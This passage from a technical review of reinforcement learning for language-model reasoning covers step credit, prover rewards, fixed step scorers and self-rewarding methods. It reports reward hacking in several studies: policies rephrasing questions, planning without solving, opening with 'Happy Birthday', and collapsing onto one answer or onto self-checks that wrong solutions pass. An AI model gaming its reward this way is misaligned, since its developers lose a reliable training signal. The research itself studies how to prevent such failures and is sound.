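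If a policy succeeds from a sound step 5% of the time, an estimate based on eight continuations will be zero in about two thirds of cases. These zeros matter less if the policy generates fresh rollouts throughout training, because the other estimates are at least 1/8 and the average over many visits is still 0.05. That is enough to favour the sound step if every alternative leads nowhere. But an alternative may currently work more often, such as trying small numbers until one fits, with a success rate of 20%. Even exact values then favour guessing, and training may make the sound step too rare for the policy to learn how to finish it. The step's current value doesn't measure how often the policy could succeed with practice, which might have been 80% of the time.

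Errors do more harm when labels are collected once, before training, because a false zero is never corrected. A hard label, which calls a step good if any rollout succeeds, would reject the sound step 66% of the time. If rollouts from a flawed step reach the right answer by luck 10% of the time, a hard label would accept that step 57% of the time. In the search for the first error, a false zero leads to the wrong half of the solution. Soft labels keep more information, but *From Static to Dynamic* treats success rates near 0 or 1 as the most certain, even though eight rollouts all fail 5% of the time when the true success rate is 31%.

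### Provers

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose judging steps by the success of a different model, the *prover*. The policy still writes the solution. The credit for a step from s to s′ is

V_policy(s′) + w [V_prover(s′) − V_prover(s)],

where each V is a success rate and w sets the prover's influence. In practice, trained networks predict the prover's success rates.

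Suppose the prover succeeds 60% of the time after the sound step and 30% after the guesswork. The policy succeeds 5% and 20% of the time, respectively, so its success rate adds 0.15 more to the guesswork's score. The prover's success rate, weighted by w, adds 0.30w more to the sound step's score. The sound step therefore scores higher overall if w is above 0.5.

Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, because training on the outcome reward already uses the policy's own advantages on average. VinePPO benefits from the policy's own rollouts because they estimate those same advantages more accurately. Very strong and very weak provers don't help either, because a very strong one succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one fails after almost any step.

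Setlur and colleagues recommend starting with best-of-K versions of the policy, which succeed if any of K attempts does. In their search experiments, K = 4 worked best. For the two steps above, best-of-4 widens the gap between success rates from 15 points to 40 (19% against 59%), while best-of-32 narrows it to 19 (81% against almost 100%). But best-of-K can never reverse the order, because if the policy succeeds more often from one step than another, so does best-of-K. It can help distinguish a slightly promising step from a hopeless one, but ranking the sound step above the guesswork requires a prover with different strengths.

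The provers used in reinforcement learning were Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters that had not been through reinforcement learning themselves. Adding their judgements to the outcome reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 points. Training with both also reached the accuracy of the outcome reward alone in about a sixth of the training. The smaller prover worked best even for the larger policy, and the policies being trained soon outperformed both provers.

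The method loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping because each step gets only its own gain under the prover. This allows the prover to change the policy's preferences, but it also leaves room for estimate exploitation. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. Rephrasing earned a high score because the prover could solve the problem just as well from the rephrased version.

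### Training against a fixed step scorer

With fresh rollouts, the policy finishes each new partial solution, and the checker scores the result. A frozen step scorer's estimates aren't checked against such results, so if it overrates some kind of text, nothing in training lowers the score.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this with a scorer trained on steps that people had marked as right or wrong, so the failures they found don't come from rollout labels. When they credited each step with the sum of all later scores, as reinforcement learning normally does, training collapsed at step 25. The scorer gave high scores to passages in which the model planned its approach and low scores to incorrect calculations, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything.

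Instead of summing scores, the PURE method gives each step up to and including the worst one the lowest score from that point on. Later steps get zero. The table shows the credit, before subtracting a baseline, for a solution whose third step is wrong.

| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
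| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit, and padding the solution with more high-scoring steps would raise the credit of every earlier step. Padding would not raise any step's credit with the minimum.

PURE raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3% using step scores alone. Training on checked answers reached 48.3% but took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. The run with step scores alone still showed reward hacking at training step 270, when the policy had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these openings high scores because it reads from left to right and can't detect that no solution will follow.

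Adding known answers for a tenth of the 8,000 problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the difference is nine answers. On the other four benchmarks the average rose by less than a point. The evidence that a few known answers stabilise training is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve the best model.

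Another option is to keep retraining the scorer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which updates its step scorer on the policy's new rollouts and their checked outcomes. A model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

### Biased critics on long answers

Rollouts take a lot of compute when solutions run to thousands of tokens, which is a reason to keep a critic and repair it. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces PPO's failure on long reasoning to two faults and corrects them with value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO).

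The critic can start out biased because developers often copy it from a reward model, which learned to score finished answers, not to predict the final score from a partial one. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), this bias pushes the policy towards shorter outputs, so it loses its long chains of reasoning. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic to match the initial policy before reinforcement learning begins.

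The other fault is that the critic's targets early in a long answer come almost entirely from its own later estimates. With TD(λ) and λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.006 in the target for a token 100 places from the end, and practically none for a token 1,000 places from the end. VC-PPO sets λ to 1 for the critic, which removes the bootstrapping, and keeps it at 0.95 for the policy to limit the noise in its updates. VC-PPO clearly outperformed PPO on mathematics, programming and science tests, and pretraining the critic was crucial.

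*VAPO* (2025) adopts both repairs. It also makes the policy's λ depend on the answer's length, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. Neither repair directly addresses the problem Kazemnejad and colleagues found, since a critic can predict outcomes well on average and still fail to rank the next steps.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), introduced in 2025, trains a model without known answers. It samples many answers to each problem, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards every sample that matches it. Intuitor, also from 2025, rewards confidence, measured by how far the model's next-token predictions are from uniform. Both methods use the model's own estimate of whether its answer is right as the reward. Estimate exploitation and reward hacking are then the same failure, because the policy can raise the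 reward just by becoming more consistent or more confident.

The early gains are large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites TTRL's result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. It also includes Intuitor among the methods that often recover most of the gain from training on known answers.

For a single problem, voting can only strengthen the answer the model already prefers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show this with the same formula that defines the drift-penalised optimum. Rewarding the majority answer multiplies its odds by e^(1/α). If a wrong answer leads with a 40% share and α is 1, its share rises to 64%. It would stay there if the penalty always referred to the original model, but in their theorem each round starts from the latest policy,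 so the share rises to 83%, then 93%, and eventually 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) followed the process for longer, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority votes for the 17,398 competition mathematics problems in the DAPO dataset. At first, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did in training with known answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice its original level, and then collapsed while the self-assigned reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly and then answered "0" because its other samples would give that answer.

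Shafayat and colleagues also ran the kind of test that the diffusion studies lack. They collected majority votes from the original model once and trained on those fixed labels, which contained its mistakes but could not change with the policy. Training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, so the collapse came mainly from the feedback between policy and labels rather than from the initial errors.

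### When the collapse happens

He et al. tested five rewards of this kind on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and all five helped at first and then did harm. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition. Training degraded more slowly with majority voting and Intuitor's confidence measure. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

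Stability also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that training with majority voting stayed stable only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics. Training with the confidence reward collapsed even for that model after about 200 steps. He et al. found that models that train longer under majority voting before collapsing also gain more from training on known answers.

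More surprisingly, the number of problems also matters. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on subsets of different sizes. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model hacked the reward with 512 or more. With 32 problems, training remained stable even when the initial vote was wrong on almost all of them, and accuracy on other tests still improved.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation using N problems with two possible answers each and one shared parameter that pushes every problem towards the same answer, such as 0. Each problem gets 1/N of the training, so its own preference strengthens more slowly as N grows. All the problems train the shared parameter, so it grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. With three samples per vote, a small shared push gets stronger as long as the problems' leading answers have less than a 79%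 share. When there are more problems, each stays undecided for longer, which gives the shared push more time to take over.

In Ding's simulations, the critical number of problems is about

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (c² ln[0.096/F]), with F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where c is the strength of the shared parameter and p is the initial share of each problem's leading answer. For c = 0.1, N_c is about 500 if p is 62% and about 4,500 if p is 73%. This would explain why confident models last longer and why Shafayat and colleagues could delay the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems. Removing the shared direction from a small Transformer prevented collapse entirely, but Ding did not test the theory on a large language model.

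The results of Wilson and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They computed each update twice from the same model answers, once using majority votes as labels and once using the known correct answers. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction in five models. Wrong votes did little damage because their errors differed from problem to problem and cancelled across the batch, whereas errors with a common pattern did not cancel. Flipping 20% of the correct labels at random left the direction unchanged, but flipping the same share according to answer length cut the cosine between the two updates to 0.29.

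These runs lasted only about 20 steps, so they fit the early rise better than the later collapse. Even in that time, training with known answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with votes raised it only to 77.2%. The errors at different steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. This could be the kind of small, shared error that grows in Ding's model.

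Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems so that errors cancel, but He and colleagues found large sets of problems dangerous. Both may be right over different periods, but nobody has yet measured the shared direction in a large model all the way to collapse.

### What an outside check can correct

Checking answers against something the policy can't influence breaks the feedback behind this collapse, because agreeing on a wrong answer no longer earns a reward. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the majority votes fell steadily before performance collapsed. Leaving out the wrong votes kept training stable, but identifying them required the correct answers.

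A model can sometimes check its own solutions without an answer key. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had each model check its own solutions. Checking a solution's arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution, and rewarding models based on these checks worked far better than rewarding confidence. The accuracy of the checks dropped around step 200, as the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that passed, and then recovered. But Qwen3-1.7B-Base succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts, so a model's check of its own work is less independent than a check by a program that computes the arithmetic.

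A partial check may be too weak to outweigh a bad estimate. Checking against known answers stabilised PURE, but the version that summed the step scores still collapsed at step 25. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in the right answer. The checker looked only at the final answer, so it accepted these solutions, as it would a lucky guess, and training collapsed within five updates.

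An outside check also doesn't protect a sound step from which the policy reaches the right answer only 5% of the time. The step gets a low value even when the checker marks every ending correctly, because 5% is the right value for the current policy. To keep the step, a developer has to go beyond what the policy can do now, for example by estimating the step's value with a prover that can finish the solution or by showing the policy how to finish it.
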